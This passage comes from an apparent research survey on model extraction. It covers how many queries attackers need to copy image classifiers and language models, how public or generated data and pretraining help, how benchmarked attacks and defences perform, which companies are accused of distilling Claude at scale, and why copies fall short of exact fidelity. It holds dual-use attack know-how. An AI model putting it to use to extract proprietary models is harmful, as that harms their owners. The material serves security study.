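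How queries are chosen seems to matter less. Shafran and colleagues cite work on active learning, the general study of which examples to have labelled. In that work, the best methods improve CIFAR-10 accuracy by up to 7% with a twentieth of the dataset and by up to 5% with a tenth.

The explanation starts with a victim whose decision boundary is a single straight line through the origin. Two well-placed points determine the line whether they lie inside or outside the domain, so out-of-domain queries work as well as in-domain ones. If the line bends outside the domain, the attacker has to learn the bends too, because it doesn't know which part of the boundary matters. This takes at least 6 points with one extra line on each side, and at least 10 with two more lines. Out-of-domain queries help only to the extent that the victim behaves similarly on them and on real inputs.

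To test this, they built a victim that returns its true scores when its confidence is high and plausible false scores otherwise. Against this victim, attackers who added out-of-domain queries did about as well as those who sent none, and sometimes worse. The effect was weaker on the language task, where the extra sentences resembled the real ones. Out-of-domain queries can therefore be made useless, but an ordinary victim lacks this defense and leaks information when it answers them, as the attacks with unrelated photographs showed.

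One supporting figure deserves less weight because it depends heavily on an adjustment to the victim's confidence scores. Shafran and colleagues estimate that a random image has a 0.00001% chance of falling in the CIFAR-10 victim's domain. They count an image as in-domain if the victim is more than 90% confident after they adjust its scores to make it less confident. Without that adjustment, 59% of random images qualify.

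A substitute trained on the true labels of in-domain images became about as accurate as one trained on the victim's answers for the same images, and learned about as fast. The victim's scores had a large advantage over its labels only when in-domain images were scarce. With 1% of the training images plus random noise, using scores instead of the victim's labels raised accuracy from 26.43% to 47.24%. With 10% of the images, it raised accuracy from 81.31% to 82.56%.

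If the victim only supplies labels, an attacker with in-domain images could get them elsewhere. MixMatch strengthens this objection by reducing the number of labels needed, whoever supplies them. At 4 cents a label, people would label 250 CIFAR-10 images for $10. The break-even price of 80 cents a query for an attacker with 3,000 images also assumes that the alternative is labelling all 60,000. Having people label the same 3,000 images would cost $120, so a query would have to cost less than 4 cents for the attack to save money.

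Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that the objection has a limit, because some labels, such as those for medical images, are expensive, and the victim model may be the cheapest source of them.

### Public images of the same classes

*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) tests how much an attacker loses by collecting similar images instead of having the victim's own. It trained 180 substitutes against each of three CIFAR-10 victims, varying the images, the number of queries, the substitute's architecture and the query strategy. The victims returned only hard labels.

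The images came from three sources: CIFAR-10 itself; CINIC-10, which extends CIFAR-10 with downscaled ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes; and Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, prompted with class names and kinds of bird, among other things. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of one substitute architecture, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, when the images were chosen at random. The victim's accuracy was 93.61%.

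| Queries | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.31 | 71.32 | 66.06 |
| 5,000 | 89.11 | 82.19 | 69.44 |
| 10,000 | 92.01 | 84.83 | 73.72 |
| 20,000 | 93.35 | 87.32 | 76.31 |
| 45,000 | 95.29 | 89.43 | 77.10 |

An attacker with CINIC-10 needs 5,000 queries to do about as well as an attacker with the victim's own images does with 1,000, and 45,000 queries to match that attacker's results with 5,000. Public images of the right classes therefore require roughly five to nine times as many queries here. The gap could be larger in practice, because CINIC-10 incorporates CIFAR-10 and some of its images may be the victim's own. Generated images are even less effective, since 45,000 of them don't match 5,000 from CINIC-10.

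These results support the view that data matter more than query strategy. With 10,000 generated images, active learning raised accuracy by 4.8 points. Replacing the generated images with CINIC-10 raised it by 11.1 points, and using the victim's own images raised it by 18.3. At 1,000 and 5,000 queries, active learning lowered accuracy against some victims, perhaps because the substitute was still too poor a guide to which images would be useful.

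The source of the images also affects whether attackers can tell how accurate their substitute is. With 1,000 generated images, the substitute scored 94.58% on images held back from training but only 66.06% on real CIFAR-10 test images, so an attacker could easily stop querying too early. With CINIC-10, whose images are harder to classify, the two figures were 64.30% and 71.32%.

### Starting from a public pretrained model

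Most of these substitutes also gained information without queries by starting from weights trained on ImageNet. The survey by Zhao and colleagues lists such pretrained models and careful choice of queries as the two main reasons in-domain attacks work. With 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, the pretrained substitute in the table above outperforms its victim, which started from random weights.

Oliynyk and colleagues also trained a smaller network, SimpleNet, from scratch on the same queries, which allows a rough estimate of how much the head start helps. The accuracies below are for the same victim as before.

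| Images | Pretrained, 1,000 queries | From scratch, 1,000 queries | Queries from scratch to match the pretrained substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.31% | 50.41% | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| CINIC-10 | 71.32% | 41.28% | just over 10,000 |
| Generated | 66.06% | 24.39% | 20,000 to 45,000 |

Pretraining appears to cut the number of queries by at least a factor of ten, with the largest savings for the worst queries. The two networks differ in architecture as well as initial weights, so the savings may not come from pretraining alone. ImageNet also contains many animals and vehicles, so a network trained on it has in effect already seen in-domain data for CIFAR-10. ImageNet pretraining would help less with extracting a victim model trained on ultrasound scans.

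A substitute without pretraining also has more trouble copying a pretrained victim. After 45,000 generated images, SimpleNet agreed with the victim trained from scratch on 68.34% of test images, but with a pretrained victim of the same architecture on only 51.01%. Oliynyk and colleagues advise training the substitute the same way as the victim.

*ShrewdAttack* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) used a pretrained model and in-domain images to copy two commercial image classifiers on Microsoft Azure. The images came from Google searches, a more realistic source for an attacker than the victim's training set. The attack removes near-duplicates by clustering, then queries the victim only on images that the substitute model still classifies with low confidence. It also discards the victim's low-confidence answers. The paper reports "substitution" scores, which measure how well the copy replaces the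 original, of 96.10% and 95.24%, with the number of queries equal to 7.32% and 5.30% of the size of the victims' training sets.

### Images that match only in part

The closest public data often share a format or general subject with the victim's data but differ in classes or collection method. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports from its own tests that extraction still recovers useful behaviour when the match is poor and queries are limited, though how much it recovers varies widely.

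In *Marich*, Karmakar and Basu (2023) attacked several victims with 959 to 8,429 queries. All the queries came from public datasets that differed from the training data, and the attack used only hard labels. Their method narrows the pool in three passes. It first takes the images the substitute is least certain about, then picks a varied subset of those, and finally keeps the ones most similar to earlier queries that the substitute still gets wrong. The last pass uses earlier queries because the attacker can't know whether the victim and substitute disagree on a new image before querying the victim.

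Querying a CIFAR-10 victim that had 91.82% accuracy with 8,429 ImageNet photographs produced a substitute with 56.11% accuracy. Oliynyk and colleagues, citing the conference version of the work, list 71.65% for about the same number of queries, but even that is below what they got from 5,000 CINIC-10 images. The selection strategy did matter here, since the best competing way of choosing from the same photographs reached only about 41% or 42%. That gain is larger than active learning usually brings with in-domain data, and it makes sense that careful selection helps more when much of the pool is irrelevant.

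Karmakar and Basu also attacked a digit classifier with 90.82% accuracy, and there the query data that more closely resembled digits worked less well. Handwritten letters produced a substitute with 73.98% accuracy after 1,863 queries, while CIFAR-10 photographs produced one with at least 81% after 959 (86.83% in the text, 81.06% in the table). The victim was a logistic regression, which has no hidden layers and only straight decision boundaries. In Shafran and colleagues' similar first example, points from anywhere can determine the boundary line, so the photographs may have been more informative than the letters because they were more varied. The result is probably weak evidence about deeper networks.

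A text experiment used more closely matched data. The victim classified BBC news articles with 98.65% accuracy. Querying it with articles from another news collection produced a substitute with 85.45% accuracy after 474 queries, according to the paper's text, or 87.01% after 1,070, according to its table. Both budgets are small, but the victim's whole training set had only 1,490 articles.

The medical case comes from *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (Raj, Swaika and colleagues, 2025). The main victim model classifies gallbladder ultrasound images as normal, benign or malignant with 90.16% accuracy. The attacker has 64 public gallbladder ultrasound videos, with 15,800 frames in total. It sends 5,000 frames to the victim model, receives hard labels, and uses the remaining frames unlabelled.

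Ordinary semi-supervised learning did not help here. Adding the unlabelled frames with FixMatch, a method from the same family as MixMatch, lowered the same network's accuracy from 66.39% to 65.57% and its fidelity from 71.31% to 66.39%. One likely reason is that guessed labels are less reliable when the images differ from the victim's training images, and training on wrong guesses reinforces them.

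Raj and colleagues' own method is more cautious. It first trains a network on the 5,000 labelled frames alone and then keeps that network fixed. A second network learns from the victim's labels and from guessed labels for those other frames on which the fixed network is more than 95% confident. The guesses combine the fixed network's scores with those of a slowly updated average of the second network, which limits the effect of a few bad batches. This raised accuracy from 66.39% to 71.31% with the same architecture and from 71.31% to 77.05% with the best one they tried. The gains are much smaller than MixMatch's on CIFAR-10, and the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 122 images, where a single image changes accuracy by 0.8 points.

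The best substitute is 13 percentage points less accurate than the victim, but more accurate than the two radiologists whose results Raj and colleagues quote for comparison (70.0% and 68.3%). This is probably the best argument that the victim is more than just a source of labels, because an attacker who paid either radiologist to label the frames might have got worse labels than the victim's. However, the public videos already had labels saying whether each case was malignant, which Raj and colleagues ignored but a real attacker could use.

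They describe 5,000 queries as an extremely small budget, which is true compared with data-free attacks. But the victim's dataset contained 1,255 images from 218 patients, so the attack used about four queries per image. On CIFAR-10, with perfectly matched unlabelled data, Jagielski and colleagues used one query for every 200 images.

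## How many queries does it take to copy a language model's abilities?

Published experiments on language models have used between 100 and nearly 4 million queries, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has accused one rival of collecting more than 151 million answers. These counts are not directly comparable. A classifier returns a label or a list of scores, but a language model returns text that may run to thousands of words. Someone who copies a language model usually wants a skill, such as writing code, and doesn't mind if the copy words its answers differently.

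### Counting tokens as well as queries

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To train a substitute on one of the victim's answers, the attacker gives it the prompt and the answer so far, then adjusts it to assign a higher probability to the token that came next. For a prompt q and an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | q, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

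where p is the substitute's probability for each token. One query that returns 1,000 tokens therefore provides 1,000 predictions to learn from, compared with one for an image classifier's hard label.

Each of those tokens is itself a kind of hard label, because the attacker sees the token that the victim chose and not the probabilities of the others. "Knowledge distillation" originally meant training a substitute to match all those probabilities. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article by one of the developers of the open language model Olmo 3, points out, that is impossible through a service that doesn't reveal them. Most people now use "distillation" for any training on a stronger model's answers. (Recovering the victim's output layer through the same interface is a separate attack with its own costs.)

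It makes sense to state these budgets in both queries and tokens. A thousand answers of 10,000 tokens and 100,000 answers of 100 tokens both total 10 million tokens, but the first set contains long chains of reasoning about fewer problems, while the second contains short replies to many. Tokens within one answer also share a subject, so they are less useful for training than the same number of tokens from separate answers.

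The number of queries depends on how many of the victim model's abilities the attacker wants to copy. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, distinguish copying one skill, such as mathematical reasoning, from copying a model's general ability to follow instructions. Copying the general ability typically takes far more queries because they have to cover many domains, while an attacker who wants one skill can use every query on it.

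Statistical theory gives a rough idea of how fast the returns from more queries diminish. For many common types of model, the gap between the error on training examples and the error on new ones shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of independent examples. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many examples, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. This rate doesn't determine the substitute's starting error, which depends heavily on what the substitute can already do.

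### The first attacks on BERT

In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019), Krishna, Tomar and colleagues copied models built on BERT, a language model anyone could download. To build a sentiment classifier, for example, a developer would add a small output layer to BERT and fine-tune it, or continue training it, on labelled sentences. Krishna and colleagues assumed the attacker would fine-tune the same public model on the victim model's answers.

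The attacker had no data from the victim's task. In one version of the attack, it sent random words, such as "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance add broader protection", which the victim sentiment model rated 76.54% negative. In the other, it sent sentences and paragraphs from Wikipedia. For tasks with two inputs, the attacker used simple rules to connect them. For example, it made a question about a passage by drawing random words from the passage, putting a word like "what" in front and adding a question mark.

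The table shows the results with Wikipedia text. The middle budget equals the size of the victim's training set, and the others are a tenth and ten times as large. Scores are accuracy in per cent, except for question answering, which uses F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. Costs are estimated from the prices of Google's services at the time.

| Task | Victim | A tenth | Same size | Ten times | Queries at the same size | Cost |
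|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST2) | 93.1 | 89.6 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 67,349 | $62 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 85.8 | 68.0 | 77.8 | 79.3 | 392,702 | $388 |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 90.6 | 72.4 | 86.1 | 89.4 | 87,599 | $115 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 76.1 | 62.1 | 66.8 | 70.3 | 9,427 | $5 |

About 6,700 queries were enough to bring the substitute within 3.5 points of the victim on sentiment classification. On yes/no questions, a substitute trained with a tenth of the query budget scored 62.1%, no better than always giving the more common answer. On MNLI, going from 393,000 queries to 3.9 million added only 1.5 points.

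Real training data improved a model far more per example than the attacker's queries did. Krishna and colleagues also trained ordinary models on a tenth of each original dataset. The question-answering model scored 84.1, while the attacker needed about 44,000 Wikipedia queries, five times as many examples, to reach 83.8. The MNLI model scored 81.9%, which the attacker did not match with any query budget in the experiment.

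Random words worked less well than Wikipedia text but still scored 79.1 on question answering at the middle budget. Returning only the most likely label instead of the scores for all labels lowered accuracy by less than one point on the three classification tasks.

The substitutes learned to answer real questions without closely matching the victim's answers to nonsense ones. On real questions, the Wikipedia-trained substitute's answers overlapped with the victim's by 86.6 F1, close to the 90.4 F1 between victims that Krishna and colleagues trained on identical data with different random seeds. On new Wikipedia passages with nonsense questions, the substitute's overlap with the victim fell to 59.2 F1, but the retrained victims' overlap with each other was also low, at 53.0 F1.

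The victim's and attacker's models also both got most of their knowledge of English from BERT's pretraining, and Krishna and colleagues found that pretraining the attacker's model made extraction easier. Pretraining makes the results for today's chatbots even harder to interpret.

### What 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries add

The most controlled comparison for current language models comes from *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a benchmark published in October 2026. Its main victim model is Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and every substitute model starts from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Both are public models that their developer had already trained to follow instructions. The victim returns only text. Each answer is limited to 1,536 tokens, so the largest budget yields at most 15.4 million tokens.

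The benchmark draws on a pool of 100,000 prompts. Four-fifths are things that real users typed to chatbots, and the rest come from eleven public datasets of mathematics, science, facts and common sense. The budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 use the first prompts in one fixed order, so each smaller set is part of the larger ones. Six attacks use the pool in different ways:

- SeqKD trains the substitute directly on the victim's full answers.
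- Model Leeching puts prompts from the pool into templates and trains only on the final answer that it extracts from each response.
- QEDKS builds its own queries. With a budget of 1,000, it starts from three seeds and adds 498 queries from templates and 499 follow-up questions.
- LoRD compares the victim's answers with candidates from the substitute and trains the substitute on those comparisons.
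- SODA starts from the SeqKD substitute and trains it to prefer the victim's answer to its own.
- GAD trains a second network to distinguish the victim's answers from the substitute's, and uses its judgements to improve the substitute.

Accuracy is the average over six public tests, including school mathematics and multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Fidelity needs a new definition, because two long answers are almost never identical. The benchmark uses BERTScore, which compares the words of two texts by meaning. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a score near 0 means the texts are about as similar as two unrelated texts. The benchmark averages this score over 3,000 prompts that no attack used.

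| Attack | Accuracy, 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 | Fidelity, 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70% | 61.10% | 60.54% | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.139 |
| SODA | 60.86% | 61.12% | 61.44% | 0.344 | 0.338 | 0.159 |
| QEDKS | 59.88% | 59.10% | 57.69% | 0.350 | 0.349 | 0.350 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68% | 61.05% | 56.30% | 0.337 | 0.073 | −0.009 |
| LoRD | – | 57.41% | – | – | 0.289 | – |
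| GAD | – | 55.80% | – | – | 0.148 | – |

Raising the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 added 0.6 points to SODA's accuracy and lowered the accuracy of the other three attacks. SeqKD goes through its data once and uses at least 32 answers for each update, so 100 queries change the substitute's weights only three or four times, in small steps. The scores after 100 queries are therefore probably close to those of the public model that the attacker started with, and they don't show that 100 queries are enough to copy a large language model. The benchmark doesn't report scores for the public model before training, or for the victim, so it is unclear how much accuracy the attacks could have gained.

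The loss of fidelity at 10,000 queries may also be due more to training than to the queries. The share of repeated four-word sequences in the substitute's answers rose from 12% to 46% for SeqKD and to 41% for SODA, which suggests that these models had started to loop. The benchmark used the same training settings for every budget, and an attacker who noticed the problem could retrain on the stored answers.

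Model Leeching lost most of its fidelity between 100 and 1,000 queries because a substitute trained on bare answers stops explaining its answers as a chatbot does. At 1,000 queries, Model Leeching had the best score on the multiple-choice test MMLU, 63.4% compared with 58.6% for SeqKD, and the worst on the mathematics test GSM8K, 77.5% compared with 84.8%. The lack of worked steps in the training text is a plausible cause of the low mathematics score. GAD showed the reverse pattern, scoring 86.1% on mathematics and only 35.1% on MMLU. With differences this large, a query budget for each skill would be more useful than one for "language ability" in general.

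The pool also gave the attacker some in-domain data. Almost 9% of its prompts came from the training sets of five of the six tests, though without the correct answers. An attacker who wanted an unusual skill might not find such prompts in public datasets.

### How much defences change the result

The benchmark tested ten defences at 1,000 queries with a different pair of models, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen victim and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen substitute that had not been trained to follow instructions. Three of the defences alter the victim's answers to make them less useful for training. One of these, ADS, shifts the victim's output towards tokens that should harm a substitute trained on them. Another, Trace Rewriting, rewrites each finished answer before the user sees it. The table shows the substitute's accuracy in per cent.

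| Attack | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62 | 56.79 | 56.55 | 57.28 |
| SODA | 57.68 | 58.26 | 57.48 | 57.09 |
| QEDKS | 63.34 | 59.83 | 63.77 | 62.56 |

The largest reduction was 3.5 points, for ADS against QEDKS, where fidelity fell from 0.142 to −0.074. Even so, the substitute was more accurate than those SeqKD and SODA produced without any defence. Two of the nine combinations slightly improved the substitute. Because the query budget was fixed, the benchmark can't measure how many extra queries would make up for a defence.

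QEDKS's lead in this table may come from its training settings rather than from better queries. It trains on its data twice and uses a learning rate ten times that of SeqKD, so its substitute changes much more during training. With the Llama models, which had less to learn, QEDKS scored two points below SeqKD at the same budget.

Six of the other defences aim to detect copying or prove it afterwards. Three hide a statistical signal in the victim's answers and look for it in the substitute. They changed accuracy by at most 0.7 points, but their evidence was often poor. In one case, a substitute trained on unmarked answers produced almost exactly as strong a signal as one trained on marked answers. The other three monitor queries, and the share of attack traffic they flagged ranged from none to all of it, depending on the attack and the detector. The benchmark checked false alarms on only four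 batches of ordinary traffic, so a reported rate of 25% means that one batch was wrongly flagged.

The tenth defence, a test of whether one model descends from another, did worse than guessing. Two of the three extracted substitutes scored lower than all four unrelated models.

Diao and colleagues propose a defence that makes each query less useful to an attacker without lowering the quality of the answers. A language model makes random choices when it writes, and their method coordinates those choices across accounts while keeping each account's answers as varied as before. In the simplest version, all accounts get the same answer to their first request, another shared answer to their second, and so on. An attacker with 50 accounts then collects 50 copies of each answer, and the theoretical gap between training error and real error is about seven times (√50) as large as it would be with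 independent answers. The practical version coordinates answers only for prompts with similar meanings. They report that it substantially weakened substitute models for mathematics, code and images.

### What companies are accused of collecting

The largest published query counts come from allegations against AI developers. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges (prompts and their answers) with Claude in violation of its terms. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the companies "with high confidence", based mainly on technical records. The post includes no response from the companies. Anthropic, which competes with them, acknowledges that distillation is also a common and legitimate training method.

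In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter seen by Reuters. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), Anthropic called it the largest known attack of its kind against the company. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, or 640,000 a day, by operators that Anthropic described as affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen.

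All the counts in this table come from Anthropic. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* added newer figures for several companies, and The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports the newer figure for Alibaba.

| Company accused | Period | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | disclosed in February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | disclosed in February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
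| MiniMax | disclosed in February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |
| Alibaba (June letter) | April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba (later count) | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |

The two Alibaba rows overlap, so they can't be added together. DeepSeek's July figure works out to more than 860,000 exchanges a day, almost six times its entire February total.

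In a joint advisory in September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. These figures are too vague to calculate the length of an exchange or the total for any one company.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cited early evidence that new methods had reduced the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%.

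### Why these volumes are not minimum budgets

Many of the exchanges had purposes other than collecting examples for a substitute to imitate. Anthropic attributed 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, and says the company used most of them to clean up text it had already collected. Anthropic also says that companies used Claude to grade other models' answers and to write new training tasks, and that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. The number of forwarded requests depends on how much those customers used the services, so it can't be used to estimate how much data a substitute needs.

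The counts also don't show what the training achieved. The accused companies have had no reason to publish how their models' skills changed with the number of answers, and they may have discarded most of the answers they collected. The counts also cover several skills, and possibly several models, at once.

The counts could also be too low. Anthropic can report only the Claude traffic that it noticed and attributed. US agencies allege that the same companies also used other American models.

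Interconnects estimates that an exchange contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which would put the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns disclosed in February at 150 to 400 billion tokens. The dataset used to fine-tune Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, equivalent to 0.8 to 2 million exchanges of that length. Again, developers chose this amount, and one skill could require far less. Interconnects thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect.

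Sources disagree about how much such data help. The US agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. In February, before the larger figures appeared, Interconnects doubted that distillation was a crucial factor in their models' abilities. It argues that answers from a leading model can produce large gains in a skill for which a developer has no training process of its own, but sometimes unexpectedly make the substitute worse.

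The best current models also depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training favours the attempts that succeed. The attempts have to come from the model being trained, so the victim's answers can't replace them. The victim can still supply tasks and grades, but the substitute may attempt a single task many times, so computing power for those attempts can matter more than the number of queries.

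## Why does a substitute trained on predictions stop short of an exact copy?

Training is so sensitive to small differences that two runs on the same data produce networks that disagree on some inputs. A substitute therefore usually falls short of an exact copy, even if the attacker has the victim's own training images. In the best-known test, the substitute matched the victim's predictions on at most about 93% of inputs. Some networks provably take infeasibly many queries to copy, although most models in use probably don't resemble them.

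### The same data, a different network

Jagielski and colleagues measured the gap on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing photographs. Their attacker was unusually strong because it had the victim's training images and knew exactly how the victim was trained. They queried the victim on those images, trained substitutes on the answers, and controlled the random initialisation and the batch order. The table shows fidelity in per cent, with ten runs per setting.

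| Shared with the victim | Test images | Adversarial images | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93.4 | 67.1 | 60.2 |
| Initialisation | 93.1 | 65.3 | 59.0 |
| Batch order | 93.2 | 65.4 | 60.2 |
| Both | 93.7 | 73.6 | 65.7 |

Sharing both raises the substitute's agreement with the victim by only 0.3 percentage points on test images. It helps more on adversarial images and random pixels, but the two models still disagree on more than a quarter of them.

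The runs in the last row used the same data, initialisation and batch order. Jagielski and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the graphics processor, which can add the same numbers in a different order each time and so round the result differently. The labels may also have contributed, since the substitute learned from the victim's outputs while the victim learned from the original labels.

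Summers and Dinneen (2021) showed in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* that a change as small as a rounding error can alter a trained network's predictions. They trained two CIFAR-10 networks identically except for one initial weight, which they changed by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic allows, for instance from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the data, one network had 41.27% accuracy and the other 30.85%. Both ended up near 90%, but across many such runs, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of test images, compared with 10.7% when the initial weights were entirely different.

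Each training step depends on the current weights, so a small difference in them slightly changes the next step, and the effect can build up over thousands of steps. It doesn't build up in networks with no hidden layer, because every run moves toward the same lowest point of the loss. When Summers and Dinneen made one-bit changes to such networks, no test prediction changed. The instability appeared when they added one hidden layer. Networks with hidden layers have many solutions that fit the training images about equally well but give different predictions on other inputs.

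In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a network with all other randomness removed, and altered one copy at different points in training. Changing a single weight early on reliably led the copies to different solutions, while the same change later did not. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. Starting a substitute from the victim's random initial weights therefore does little to make it an exact copy, but starting from the same pre-trained weights may help more.

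### Where the disagreements fall

Jagielski and colleagues ranked the Fashion-MNIST test images by how typical they are of their class. Nearly all of 90 trained models gave the same label on roughly the more typical half, so most disagreements were on the less typical images.

*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) found that two networks trained separately in the same way disagree about as often as each is wrong. It proved this for cases where the combined votes of many runs are well calibrated. Suppose 70% of runs call a certain kind of blurry image a cat and 30% call it a dog, and 70% of such images really are cats. A run chosen at random is then wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, and two runs disagree with the same probability.

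A substitute should match the victim somewhat more closely than a separately trained network would, because it learns from the victim's answers. This held on Fashion-MNIST, where the victim was wrong on about 10% of test images and the substitutes disagreed with it on 6.6%.

Substitutes copy a victim's correct answers far better than its mistakes. Oliynyk and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 victim using 45,000 of the original training images and a substitute with the same architecture. The victim misclassified 639 of the 10,000 test images. The substitute matched 98.4% of the victim's correct answers but only 135 of its mistakes, or 21%. Against two other victims, substitutes repeated 44% and 51% of the mistakes. In those two cases, both models had started from scratch or both from ImageNet weights, and Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that this shared starting point explains the higher rates.

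### Failing to match the queries themselves

Different solutions that fit the same data explain only part of the gap. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that a substitute often fails to match the victim even on the images used to train it. They were studying distillation rather than theft, but the procedure is the same. Their victim was a CIFAR-100 classifier, and the substitute had the same architecture, so the victim's own weights would have given a perfect match. The substitute agreed with the victim on 78.95% of training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83.3% after 5,000 passes.

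They then started substitutes part of the way towards the victim's trained weights:

start = λ · (victim's final weights) + (1 − λ) · (random weights)

With λ at 0.25 or below, training settled on a worse solution. At 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Starting from the weights the victim had before training made no difference. Fidelity on test images was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from an unrelated random start.

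More queries can improve the substitute without making it an exact copy. In an experiment with a larger network, adding 50,000 synthetic images raised fidelity on test images, but it stayed below 80%. Agreement on the training images fell to 95% because the larger set was harder to fit.

### How high is the ceiling?

Later work sometimes treats the Fashion-MNIST result as a general limit. Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, cite 93.4% as the maximum fidelity reached in that experiment and say that such limits led researchers to develop direct weight recovery. Other measurements, all using a substitute with the victim's architecture, show that maximum fidelity depends heavily on the victim.

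| Victim | Measured by | Victim's accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | Stanton and colleagues | 70.5% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10, SimpleNet | Oliynyk and colleagues | 91.76% | 90.61% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Jagielski and colleagues | about 90% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 from scratch | Oliynyk and colleagues | 93.61% | 93.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 pretrained | Oliynyk and colleagues | 97.14% | 96.84% |
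| MNIST, trained on 200 digits | Stanton and colleagues | 84% to 86% | over 99% |

The last row is the most encouraging for an attacker. The victim was a small network, and the substitute learned from the victim's answers to 60,000 MNIST digits and up to 698,000 other handwritten characters, at least 300 times as many images as the victim had trained on. Since the victim was wrong on about 15% of test images, the substitute must have copied nearly all of its mistakes. Fidelity can therefore exceed the victim's accuracy, though Oliynyk and colleagues describe that accuracy as a strict limit.

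Fidelity can also overstate how much a substitute has learned about its victim, because good classifiers agree on easy images whether or not one has copied the other. In Stanton and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, substitutes trained to copy one victim often agreed with a second victim almost as well as substitutes trained on the second victim's answers.

Newer measurements still fall short of 100% fidelity. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a gap on every dataset and at every dataset size it tested. *ADS-C* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports fidelity of 83% on CIFAR-10 and 49% on CIFAR-100 against an undefended victim. The ADS-C figures come from one training setup and may not be the highest an attacker could achieve.

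### Behaviour hidden in a corner of the input space

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that a small network can be impossible to copy exactly without an enormous number of queries, whatever method the attacker uses. In a slightly simplified version of their construction, three ReLU neurons detect one secret brightness v of one pixel x:

spike(x) = ReLU(x − v + 1) − 2 · ReLU(x − v) + ReLU(x − v − 1)

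A spike function equals 1 if x is v and 0 at every other whole number. The network applies one to each of k pixels, each with its own secret value v. A final ReLU adds the k spikes and subtracts k − 1, so the output is 1 if every pixel has its secret value and 0 otherwise. If each pixel can take p values, the network outputs 1 on a fraction p⁻ᵏ of the possible inputs. Each unsuccessful query rules out one combination, so finding the right one takes on the order of pᵏ queries.

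Ordinary 8-bit pixels can take 256 values, so p = 256. Two secret pixels require six neurons in the first layer and up to 65,536 queries. Three require nine neurons and up to 16.8 million queries. Five require 15 neurons, one fewer than the small MNIST network has, and up to 1.1 trillion queries, which would take about 35 years at a thousand queries per second.

This rules out a guarantee of functional equivalence, for weight recovery as well as for training, but it doesn't rule out high fidelity. A substitute that always returns 0 agrees with the five-pixel network on all but one in 1.1 trillion inputs. The difference would matter mainly if someone had planted a secret trigger in the victim. An attacker couldn't count on being able to check for a trigger. Jagielski and colleagues proved that deciding whether two networks agree on every input is NP-hard even with both sets of weights, so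 no known method is fast in every case.

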